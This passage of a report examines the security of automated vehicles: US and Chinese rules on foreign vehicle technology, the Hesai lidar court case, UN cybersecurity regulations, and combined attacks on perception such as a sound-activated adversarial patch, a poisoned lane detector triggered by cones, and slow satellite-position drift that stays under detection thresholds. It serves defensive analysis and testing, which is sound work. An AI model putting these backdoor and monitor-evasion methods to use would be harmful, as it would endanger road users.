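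Ford needed permission for the Lincoln Nautilus because workers in China install software that Ford developed in the United States. Tracing software back through suppliers is even harder. According to AsiaOne, the suppliers' association MEMA asked the department before the final rule whether one line of code from a banned source would count.

Congress is considering a stricter, permanent version of the current rule. The Connected Vehicle Security Act would also cover Iran and North Korea and be harder for a later administration to reverse. ASA's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved it on 22 July. The bill's sponsors postponed a fast-track Senate vote in September to win over one more senator, according to Dautermann (2026) in *Foley Automotive Update*.

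The carmakers' lobby group supports a ban partly to keep out subsidised competitors, so its security arguments also serve a commercial interest. ConsumerAffairs' *Automakers urge Congress to permanently ban Chinese vehicles* describes complications with a ban, including Waymo's use of vehicles from Zeekr, another Geely company. Waymo adds its own driving system to these vehicles. Under the current rule, a company that adds automated driving to a finished vehicle counts as a manufacturer, which may help Waymo. Senator Ted Cruz warned that a separate proposal to exclude any company with more than 15% Chinese ownership could keep out Mercedes-Benz.

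Another US agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has begun to regulate individual chips. Since 13 October 2026 it has refused to authorise new radio equipment that contains certain processing components from companies on its security list. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the FCC first used the rule against a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera, both with chips from the Huawei subsidiary HiSilicon. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) points out that there is no central list of all the companies whose chips would trigger the ban, so manufacturers have to trace the ownership of chip suppliers themselves.

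### The dispute over Chinese lidar

The Commerce rule leaves out lidar, but other US measures affect Chinese lidar makers, including Hesai, the Shanghai company that makes the XT32 and AT128. The Defense Department put Hesai on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024, a year before the Commerce rule. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, explains that the Defense Department may not buy from a listed company, and that the Homeland Security and Energy departments may not give it certain contracts, grants or loans. Private carmakers can still buy Hesai's lidars.

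Hesai sued, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had violated Hesai's right to due process by listing the company without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The government argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their foreign ties. Judge Garcia, who wrote the decision, found that the government had not explained how this applied to a publicly traded company that was already on the list. The listing remains in force while the department reconsiders it, according to *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says* (Clough, 2026). The department had also put Hesai on a new version of the list in June.

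Hesai says there was no legitimate basis for listing it, according to Global Times' *Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD's 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), and has long said that its products are for civilian use. The judges did not decide whether the evidence against Hesai was sufficient. Even if it was, being listed is not evidence of a security flaw in a company's lidar, because the list concerns ties to the Chinese military.

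Two bills would go further. The SAFE LiDAR Act would bar new purchases of Chinese lidar after three years and give operators of critical infrastructure five years to replace existing equipment, according to Claims Journal's *Bill Seeks Phase-Out of Chinese Sensors in Self-Driving Cars* (2025). The bill was still with House committees in August 2026. A separate bill would stop the US Transportation Department from using Chinese lidar. The Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester says the Senate version of that second bill would cover every lidar company on the Defense Department's list, which makes Hesai's court case more important.

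Supporters of the bans give two main reasons, spying and sabotage. Spying is a concern because lidar records detailed 3D information about its surroundings. On sabotage, Carrier Management (2025) reported warnings that someone could hack Chinese lidars and disable them from space during a conflict. Liang and Hu (2025) replied in a Chinese state newspaper article, *Crackdowns on Chinese Lidar Can't Mask U.S. Industry Plight*, that the bill's sponsor had made his claims without evidence.

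Spying requires a way to get the data out. Hesai says its lidars cannot transmit data wirelessly. If so, the data could leave only through the car's own connection, which the carmaker can monitor and the Commerce rule already regulates. Sabotage needs no outgoing connection, because hidden firmware could wait for a date. A lidar is also built to receive light, so a particular pattern of laser light could in principle trigger the firmware remotely. Triggering it from space would be harder, because many forward-facing lidars cover only 10 to 15 degrees above the horizon and would not detect light from a satellite overhead.

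No published examination seems to have found a backdoor in a Hesai lidar. The laser attacks by Sato and colleagues on the XT32 and AT128 are not evidence of one, because an outsider could carry them out without the manufacturer's help. Research on lidar malware shows what a dishonest supplier might do, but it isn't evidence that Hesai has done it. The US government may have classified evidence, but the public case against Hesai rests mainly on the company's ties and on what the Chinese state could demand of it.

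A clean inspection covers only the firmware version inspected, and the next update could change that firmware. This is the strongest argument for restricting a supplier instead of testing its product. The argument is much weaker if the carmaker blocks direct updates from the supplier and reviews each new version, although reviewers can miss well-hidden code.

### UN regulations and Chinese counterparts

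Europe's main vehicle rules apply to every manufacturer regardless of nationality. UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must identify risks, including those from suppliers, and test its protections. It must also monitor for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. It cannot sell a vehicle without approval. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan from the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not meet the rules.

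Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle has and determine whether a change affects the vehicle's approval. A new perception model that affects when the car brakes could therefore require further approval, even if the hardware stays the same. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

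The regulations set out what a manufacturer must achieve but leave it to choose much of the engineering. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary international standard from 2021, to show that they comply. It calls for them to analyse threats from the first design to the end of support and to agree with each supplier who is responsible for which security task. For example, a lidar supplier might have to report a flaw in its firmware, while the carmaker decides how quickly to update the cars. The standard does not require a particular form of encryption or a test against adversarial patches.

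These rules suit hacks like the one on the Jeep better than attacks on perception. Regulation 155's list of threats gives a magnet held near a gearbox sensor as its example of sensor manipulation. A manufacturer could add printed patterns and laser spoofing to its own risk analysis, but the regulation sets no success rate that a detector must achieve against them. The regulation also does not apply in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

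In 2024 China adopted two mandatory standards of its own, GB 44495 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates. They have applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 2028. They resemble the UN rules but include more specific technical tests. In 2025 China also tightened its control of updates, so manufacturers must notify the authorities before sending them out and need approval for some changes to automated driving.

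Chinese authorities have acted on the same fear of foreign cars that led to the US rule. They restricted Teslas at military sites in 2021 because of the cars' cameras, and limit how foreign companies may collect mapping data. The EU has not banned Chinese vehicle technology, but in January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would allow restrictions on high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors, potentially including connected vehicles.

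### Which remedy stops which attack

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the programs in a product and their versions. It is most useful after someone has found a flaw. Once Freund had reported the XZ backdoor, a company with a good inventory could search for the two affected versions within minutes. Before that, the inventory would have listed XZ Utils as an ordinary, up-to-date component. Inventories also help companies comply with country bans, if suppliers know and disclose what their own suppliers use.

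Signed firmware stops an intruder who can reach the car or the update server but lacks the key. It would have blocked the crucial step in the Jeep attack, but it does nothing against a dishonest employee with signing rights or an attack like SolarWinds. Having two independent teams build the update from the same source code and compare the hashes would help, because a difference would reveal that one build system had changed the program. If the malicious code is already in the source, though, both teams will produce the same compromised update.

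Hardware attestation lets a carmaker check what software a car is running. When the car starts, a protected chip hashes the software and signs the hashes, and a server compares them with the approved values. This can reveal that someone altered a detector in a workshop. Like other hash checks, it cannot expose a backdoor in an approved model or a hardware trojan inside the accelerator.

Using a second supplier can keep a single compromise from affecting the whole fleet. Suppose each of two lidar makers has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, and each equips half the cars. The chance that the whole fleet is affected falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least half of it is affected rises to about 2%. Fitting both lidars to every car can protect the fleet better, if the car can detect a disagreement and stop safely with either one. Both approaches help less if the two companies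 use the same chip or software library, which the carmaker may not know without an inventory of components.

Country bans address the threat that technical measures handle worst, a supplier whose government orders it to misuse legitimate access. Other attacks can exploit products from any country. The vulnerable Jeep was made by an established Western manufacturer, and the SolarWinds backdoor came in an update from an American company. A ban on new purchases also leaves existing cars on the road for years, and their makers keep whatever remote access they already have.

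For automated vehicles, the most urgent step seems to be securing updates, because an attacker who controls them can undo almost any other protection. A carmaker that lets no supplier update a sensor directly, keeps its signing keys offline and compares independent builds would be protected against most of the documented attacks, wherever its parts came from. The case for banning Chinese connectivity and driving software is stronger than the public case for banning lidar hardware. That software can communicate with the outside or control the car, while a lidar without a transmitter needs other parts to do either.

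## Why campaigns that combine several attacks are harder to assess

A multi-vector campaign is a planned series or combination of attacks that use different routes towards one aim. A carmaker that checks its updates, chips and cameras separately can miss an attack that depends on two of them. Researchers have nearly always tested one attack at a time, and their results are a poor guide to what a combination would do.

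### Simultaneous, sequential and fleet-wide campaigns

In a simultaneous campaign, two or more attacks act on the same vehicle at once. The best-tested example uses sound to activate a printed patch that is otherwise harmless.

In a sequential campaign, an early step prepares a later one, possibly months ahead. Suppose someone at a labelling company poisons the training images for a lane detector, as in the traffic-cone backdoor that Han and colleagues built. The carmaker trains the detector, tests it and releases it in a correctly signed update. The cars drive normally until someone places two cones beside a bend in the arrangement that triggers the backdoor. An inspector who saw only the cones would think they were misplaced, and tests of the detector without that arrangement would show it working normally.

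The steps can also follow each other within seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could keep a car stuck at an intersection by repeatedly creating false objects and false predictions of how other vehicles will move.

A fleet-wide campaign uses the same attack on many vehicles. If every car in a city had the poisoned lane detector, a few people with cones could trigger it at twenty junctions in one evening. Each incident would look like a single car's mistake, even though together they could close the roads around a hospital. Activists in San Francisco ran a simple fleet-wide campaign by putting cones on robotaxis, without altering any software.

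### A patch that needs sound

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a printed patch that an attacker can activate with sound. Sound can blur the picture from a stabilised camera, and the patch is designed to fool a detector only when the image is blurred in a particular direction. It can stand beside a road without affecting ordinary cars, while a car that the attacker targets with sound detects, for example, a stop sign that isn't there. Normal adversarial patches affect every passing car, so a carmaker's test vehicle might discover one.

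In simplified form, the researchers looked for the patch $p$ that solves

$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{on}}\big(f_\theta(B(x\oplus p))\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{off}}\big(f_\theta(x\oplus p)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x\oplus p$ is an image with the patch in it, $B$ applies the blur and $f_\theta$ is the detector. $L_{\text{on}}$ is small when the detector makes the intended mistake on the blurred image, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is small when it is correct on the sharp one. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The average covers many backgrounds, positions and viewing conditions.

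In digital tests on three detectors, the patch hid an object in 88.4% of attempts and created one in 91.9%. An attempt counted only if the detector was also right when the trigger was absent. Simulated motion blur typical of ordinary driving at 40 to 60 km/h never activated the patch by accident. Across 15 other combinations of blur strength and direction, accidental activation averaged 1% and reached at most 10%, with a blur in one of the trigger directions but half as strong as the trigger.

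The road tests are less convincing. Zhu and colleagues drove a small automated vehicle, under 3 metres long, with a smartphone as its camera. In the best stretch of 150 consecutive frames, the attack that hides objects worked in every frame and the attack that creates them worked in 86.4%. Choosing the best stretch makes the attacks look more consistent than they were over a whole drive. In the standard set-up, the researchers attached the sound source to the vehicle near the camera. They also tried sending the sound from a following car and from the roadside, but the greatest range in any set-up was about 6 metres. They ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards, so no vehicle braked in response.

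Even so, the experiment shows that two attacks can seem minor when tested separately but make the car fail when combined. Tested alone, the patch would cause almost no errors and the sound would blur the picture.

### Too many combinations to test

Zhang and colleagues sort the published sensor attacks into 34 classes. The number of different pairs is

$$\binom{34}{2}=\frac{34\times33}{2}=561,$$

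and the number of triples is 5,984. If the order of the attacks matters, as it does in a sequential campaign, there are 1,122 pairs. A laboratory that tested the 561 unordered pairs at three speeds and in three kinds of light, with ten repeats each, would need 50,490 runs. At ten minutes a run, that is more than 8,400 hours. The list covers sensor attacks only, so hardware trojans and malicious updates would add to the total.

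These figures overstate the number of real threats. Many pairs make no sense, such as any that include a lidar attack on a car without lidar. A few of the 34 classes are already combinations, including the sound-activated patch. But even if nine out of ten pairs were irrelevant, 56 would remain, and someone would have to decide which to leave out before knowing how any of them behaved.

### Attacks that strengthen or cancel each other

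An assessor cannot predict how often combined attacks will succeed by adding up their separate success rates. Suppose a detector gives a van a score of 0.9 and reports every object that scores above 0.4. A patch on the van lowers the score by 0.3, and so does a film on the camera lens. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.6, so the car detects the van every time. If the effects add up, both attacks together leave a score of 0.3, and the car misses the van every time.

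Attacks can also interfere with each other. A laser bright enough to saturate the camera would wipe out the fine pattern of a sticker in the same part of the image. Blur would ruin many printed patches too, and the sound-activated patch works only because its designers optimised it for the blurred image.

Safeguards can also fail together. Treating camera and lidar misses as independent understates how often both sensors miss the same object. Zhang and colleagues point to another shared weakness, the car's estimate of its own position. Object detection, prediction and planning all depend on this estimate, so one wrong estimate can cause errors in several modules that an engineer might count as separate protections.

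Wong and colleagues attacked the driving agent TCP with a road patch that misled its network, but the agent's route check, which relies on satellite positioning, kept the car in its lane. A false satellite signal that shifted the car's estimated position in the right direction might remove that protection. No published test seems to combine the two attacks.

### Small steps and ordinary faults

Positioning software compares each new satellite measurement with the position it expected, and can reject a measurement that differs too much. Suppose it rejects differences above 0.5 metres and otherwise moves its estimate by a fifth of the difference. An attacker who keeps the false signal 0.4 metres from the expected position moves the estimate by 8 centimetres per update. At ten updates a second, the estimate is 2 metres off after 2.5 seconds, and the software has not rejected any of the measurements.

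Other sensors would normally correct an error in the position estimate. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Junjie Shen and colleagues that avoids this correction by acting when the satellite signal can override the more reliable sensors.

Defenders can add up small errors instead of judging each one separately. With $r_t$ as the difference at update $t$, a cumulative check computes

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\; S_{t-1}+|r_t|-k\big)$$

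and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit. If $k$, the error that the check tolerates, is 0.2 metres and the limit is 2 metres, the attack triggers the alarm after ten updates, when the estimate has moved 0.8 metres. An attacker who stays at 0.2 metres avoids the alarm but needs 5 seconds instead of 2.5 to move the estimate by 2 metres. In a campaign, the small errors can also occur in different places, for example a slightly dim camera image, slightly late lidar data and a slightly wrong position. A check on one sensor would not add these together.

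The errors may also look like everyday faults, since lenses get dirty, data arrives late and satellite-navigation positions drift without any attacker. Suppose one in 1,000 unexplained braking events is an attack, and a test flags 90% of attacks but also 5% of ordinary faults. For every attack it flags, it will flag about 55 ordinary faults. Investigators who find a plausible harmless cause for the first few dozen flagged events have good reason to stop looking.

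Nguyen and colleagues found that different attacks left different traces on their small robot cars, which could help engineers tell them apart. False lane lines from a projector changed the steering but barely affected processing time. Delaying or dropping camera images lowered the frame rate but had little effect on the steering. A digital attack that recalculated its changes to the image many times affected both steering and timing. But the researchers compared attacks of only one kind at a time. A monitor trained on these patterns could misclassify false lane lines combined with delayed images as the digital attack, and engineers would then search the car's software instead of the road.

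### Wrong labels, late data and a shifted position

Zhang and colleagues propose 12 attacks that they consider under-explored, several of which involve more than one sensor or pass errors from one module to the next. They tested the effects of three of these attacks in experiments with wrong labels, delayed lidar data and a shifted position.

In the label experiment, half a second of flips between "car" and "motorcycle" was enough. An attacker might cause these flips through the camera, the lidar or both, for example with a screen that shows an adversarial pattern at chosen moments. The car stays visible throughout, so a check that tests only whether both sensors detect an object would raise no alarm.

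The experiment delayed the lidar data by one second. Earlier studies of badly synchronised sensors typically assumed gaps of less than half a second, but attacks that overload a detector have in some cases caused delays of more than 8 seconds. An attacker who slows one sensor's processing does not have to control where a false object appears. However, the network in the experiment is known to be particularly sensitive to late lidar data.

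False satellite signals, sound aimed at the car's motion sensors, or both might produce the third experiment's small position error without any object on the road. The researchers report a false prediction for one shift, so it is unclear how many other shifts of the same size would have had any effect.

In all three experiments, the researchers showed individual scenes rather than success rates and did not carry out two physical attacks together. They present the tests as proofs of concept and say that judging feasibility would take further real-world evaluation.

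### How threat analysis scores an attack

Carmakers assess such dangers through threat analysis and risk assessment, often abbreviated to TARA, which the standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes. The team lists what needs protecting, such as the output of the pedestrian detector, and what harm could follow if an attacker corrupted it. It then works out attack paths, the steps that lead to the harm. The team rates the impact of the harm and the feasibility of each path, typically from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker would need. A common way to combine the ratings is

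$$R=g\big(I,\ \max_i F_i\big),$$

where $I$ is the impact, $F_i$ the feasibility of path $i$, and $g$ a table that converts the two ratings into a level of risk. The team then decides which risks to reduce and which to accept.

Basing the rating on the most feasible path is sensible if the attacker will choose the easiest one, but the rating does not account for the number of paths. If each of three independent paths has a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%, yet the highest chance for any single path is still 5%.

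Combinations can drop out at several points in the process:

| Stage of the analysis | Usual treatment | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | The team sets aside threats that cause little harm | A harmless patch that another attack can activate |
| Dividing the work | Each supplier analyses its own part | A hidden change in a part that someone triggers from the road |
| Rating feasibility | The team rates each path separately | Small attacks that add up, or one that disables the safeguard against another |
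| Crediting safeguards | Two safeguards count as two obstacles | A shared position estimate, chip or software library |
| Rating impact | Safety ratings describe how badly a person could be injured | The number of vehicles affected at once |

A team would probably drop the sound-activated patch at the first of these stages. It might rate the patch as harmless because no detector misreads it on its own, and rate a brief blur from a loudspeaker as a minor fault. Neither would justify further work, so nobody would assess the two together.

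The standard does not require these omissions, since a path can have several steps and a company can add fleet size to its impact ratings. They come mostly from limited time, divided responsibilities and the difficulty of imagining a combination that nobody has published. Jing (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles*, interviewed 15 industry experts and concluded that current practice and regulations have significant limitations.

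### Attack graphs and CarVal

An attack graph records the steps towards a harmful outcome and how they depend on each other. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed. If the steps are independent and step $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$, then

$$P_{\text{all}}=\prod_j p_j,\qquad P_{\text{any}}=1-\prod_j(1-p_j).$$

Suppose an attacker can corrupt a lane detector through the labelling company, with a 2% chance of success, or through the training servers, with a 3% chance. The chance that at least one route works is about 4.9%. If placing the cones then makes a car leave its lane half the time, the whole attack has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding. In practice the numbers would be guesses, but the graph still shows that checking the finished model for backdoors would protect against both routes.

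Jing's CarVal method finds such paths automatically. An analyst describes the car as a set of facts, such as which computers can send messages to each other, and general rules connect these facts. For example, one rule might be that an attacker who controls computer A also gains control of computer B if A can send B commands that B accepts without checking. The software, written in a logic language called Datalog, applies the rules repeatedly to link the steps into paths and assesses the risk of each.

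The rules draw on an improved database of 28 threats in seven groups, which Jing derived from the interviews. In a study of five real cars, one attack path worked on three. It ran from the web browser in the entertainment system, past the gateway that separates the car's internal networks, to a computer that controls body functions. Other paths began with the owner's phone app, the manufacturer's server or a malicious app in the entertainment system.

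These results are strong evidence that multi-step attacks exist in production cars and that a systematic search can find them. But all five demonstrated paths went through computers and networks, where a step either gives the attacker control or doesn't. A sticker that fools a camera in 60% of frames, depending on speed and light, is much harder to express as a rule with only those two outcomes. An automatic search also finds only combinations that its rules allow, so no search would have found that blur can activate a patch before someone had written a rule for it.

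Zhang and colleagues' error maps are attack graphs for perception in which the nodes are errors rather than computers. A connection can require several errors at once. For example, the graph for the sound-activated patch joins the blur and the patch with an "and" because the attack needs both. Of the experts who reviewed the graphs, 73% thought a specialist could draw one for a familiar paper in under an hour.

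The researchers also had three language models draft the graphs from published papers. Between 65% and 70% of the drafts contained no errors. The models also proposed stronger attacks, and experts judged 80% to 100% of these valid. Screening hundreds of pairs on paper therefore seems feasible, as long as experts check the results. It would help researchers choose which pairs to test but could not replace the tests.

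### Gaps in the experiments

Two reviews found very little work on coordinated attacks. Zhang and colleagues found four fusion tests among 59 attacks. Khan and colleagues found that seven of 48 studies attacked systems with fusion, and three of those seven disturbed only one sensor. Of the 48 studies, 15 included real-world tests, and even fewer covered different weather and lighting. The two reviews chose their papers differently and include some of the same papers, so their counts cannot be added together.

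Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually over a vehicle's years of service. Malware might, for example, rotate the stored alignment between camera and lidar by a hundredth of a degree a day. After 100 days, the two sensors' measured positions for an object 60 metres away would differ by about a metre. The satellite attack described above also works gradually, but over a single drive.

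Practical obstacles explain much of the lack of results on combined attacks. Khan and colleagues point out that a joint attack needs equipment for each sensor and close coordination. Manufacturers rarely give academics access to their fusion software. Common simulators do not reproduce how a laser saturates a camera or how a lidar processes a false pulse. Few research groups have experts in lidar signals, neural networks and vehicle engineering. The lack of results is therefore weak evidence either way about whether combined attacks work.

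Sequential campaigns have received even less attention. Researchers have built backdoors and trojans and triggered some of them with real objects, but they inserted the changes themselves, as a dishonest supplier would. There seems to be no published trial in which a hidden change got past a manufacturer's normal checks and then affected a car on a road.

### The case against complicated attacks

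A campaign that needs every step to work becomes less likely to succeed with each added step. Five independent steps that each work 80% of the time will all succeed in about 33% of attempts. If each step also carries a 10% risk of discovery, the attacker has about a 41% chance of being caught over the five steps. Additional steps also usually require more people and equipment, and leave more traces.

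Attacks are hard to coordinate even when each one works alone. A laser has to stay aimed at a moving lidar while a second device disturbs the camera, and both have to produce an error in the same place. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks running through detection, tracking and prediction would need high precision over many frames. They also consider sound and electromagnetic attacks hard to carry out, because the source must be close, well aligned and strong enough to overcome background noise and shielding.

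Simple disruption takes much less time and money than a combined attack. Someone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it or putting a cone on it, and most known incidents on public roads are of this kind. Most attackers would have little reason to spend months on a supply-chain backdoor and a roadside trigger.

This argument is convincing for vandals, protesters and most criminals, but weaker for a state or a well-funded group that wants to cause a crash, stay unidentified or stop thousands of cars at once. Such an attacker can prepare the early steps slowly and abandon any that fail. They can also target a whole fleet. An attack that works on 2% of cars has about an 87% chance of working on at least one of 100, if the outcomes are independent. Some combinations also don't need precise timing, because a backdoor can stay dormant indefinitely until its trigger appears, and a printed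 patch stays where someone has put it.

### Tests that would narrow the uncertainty

A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. Its instructions should name an outcome, such as making the car stop on a bridge, rather than a method, so that the team can combine attacks. The team should also record the time, money and failed attempts behind each success, because published papers seldom report how many attempts failed. Some members could place a harmless hidden change in a supplier's component to test whether it gets past the carmaker's usual checks, as backdoor studies have assumed.

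A red team's failure to compromise a car does not prove that the car is safe. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. A failure is more informative when the team had plenty of time and knew how the defences worked.

Hardware-in-the-loop trials connect a vehicle's real computer to a simulator that supplies the sensor data. Engineers can repeat the same simulated drive toward a stopped van thousands of times, with the complete driving software and real processing delays. To find out whether two attacks interact, they need runs with neither attack, each attack alone and both together. Suppose the car fails to stop in 2% of runs without an attack, 6% with an adversarial patch, 5% with delayed lidar data and 40% with both. If the attacks acted independently, the failure rate with both would be about 9%, so most of the failures would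 come from the interaction between them.

Testers don't need to run all 561 pairs this way. They could start with attacks that a particular safeguard stopped and add an attack on that safeguard. For example, they could combine a false satellite signal with the steering patch that failed against TCP. The simulated data must also reproduce the physical effect of each attack, or the trial will have the same weakness as digital tests. Khan and colleagues recommend controlled test-track studies as well as hardware-in-the-loop trials, and track measurements could show whether the simulated blur, false points and delays are realistic.

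Fleet-wide monitoring can reveal patterns that no single car could detect. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day and brake for no visible reason once every 10,000 kilometres. The company would expect about 20 such events a day, so three more would not stand out. But if the events are spread evenly over 2,000 stretches of road, three on the same stretch in one day should happen by chance only about once in eight years. The company could also group events by software version, chip batch or lidar supplier, which might expose a compromised part.

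A cluster of events is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack, because a shiny bridge joint or a confusing shadow can also make cars brake repeatedly in one place. Companies whose cars share a component would also have to compare events with each other. Even good monitoring cannot detect a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, so a well-prepared fleet-wide campaign could go unnoticed until the attack begins.
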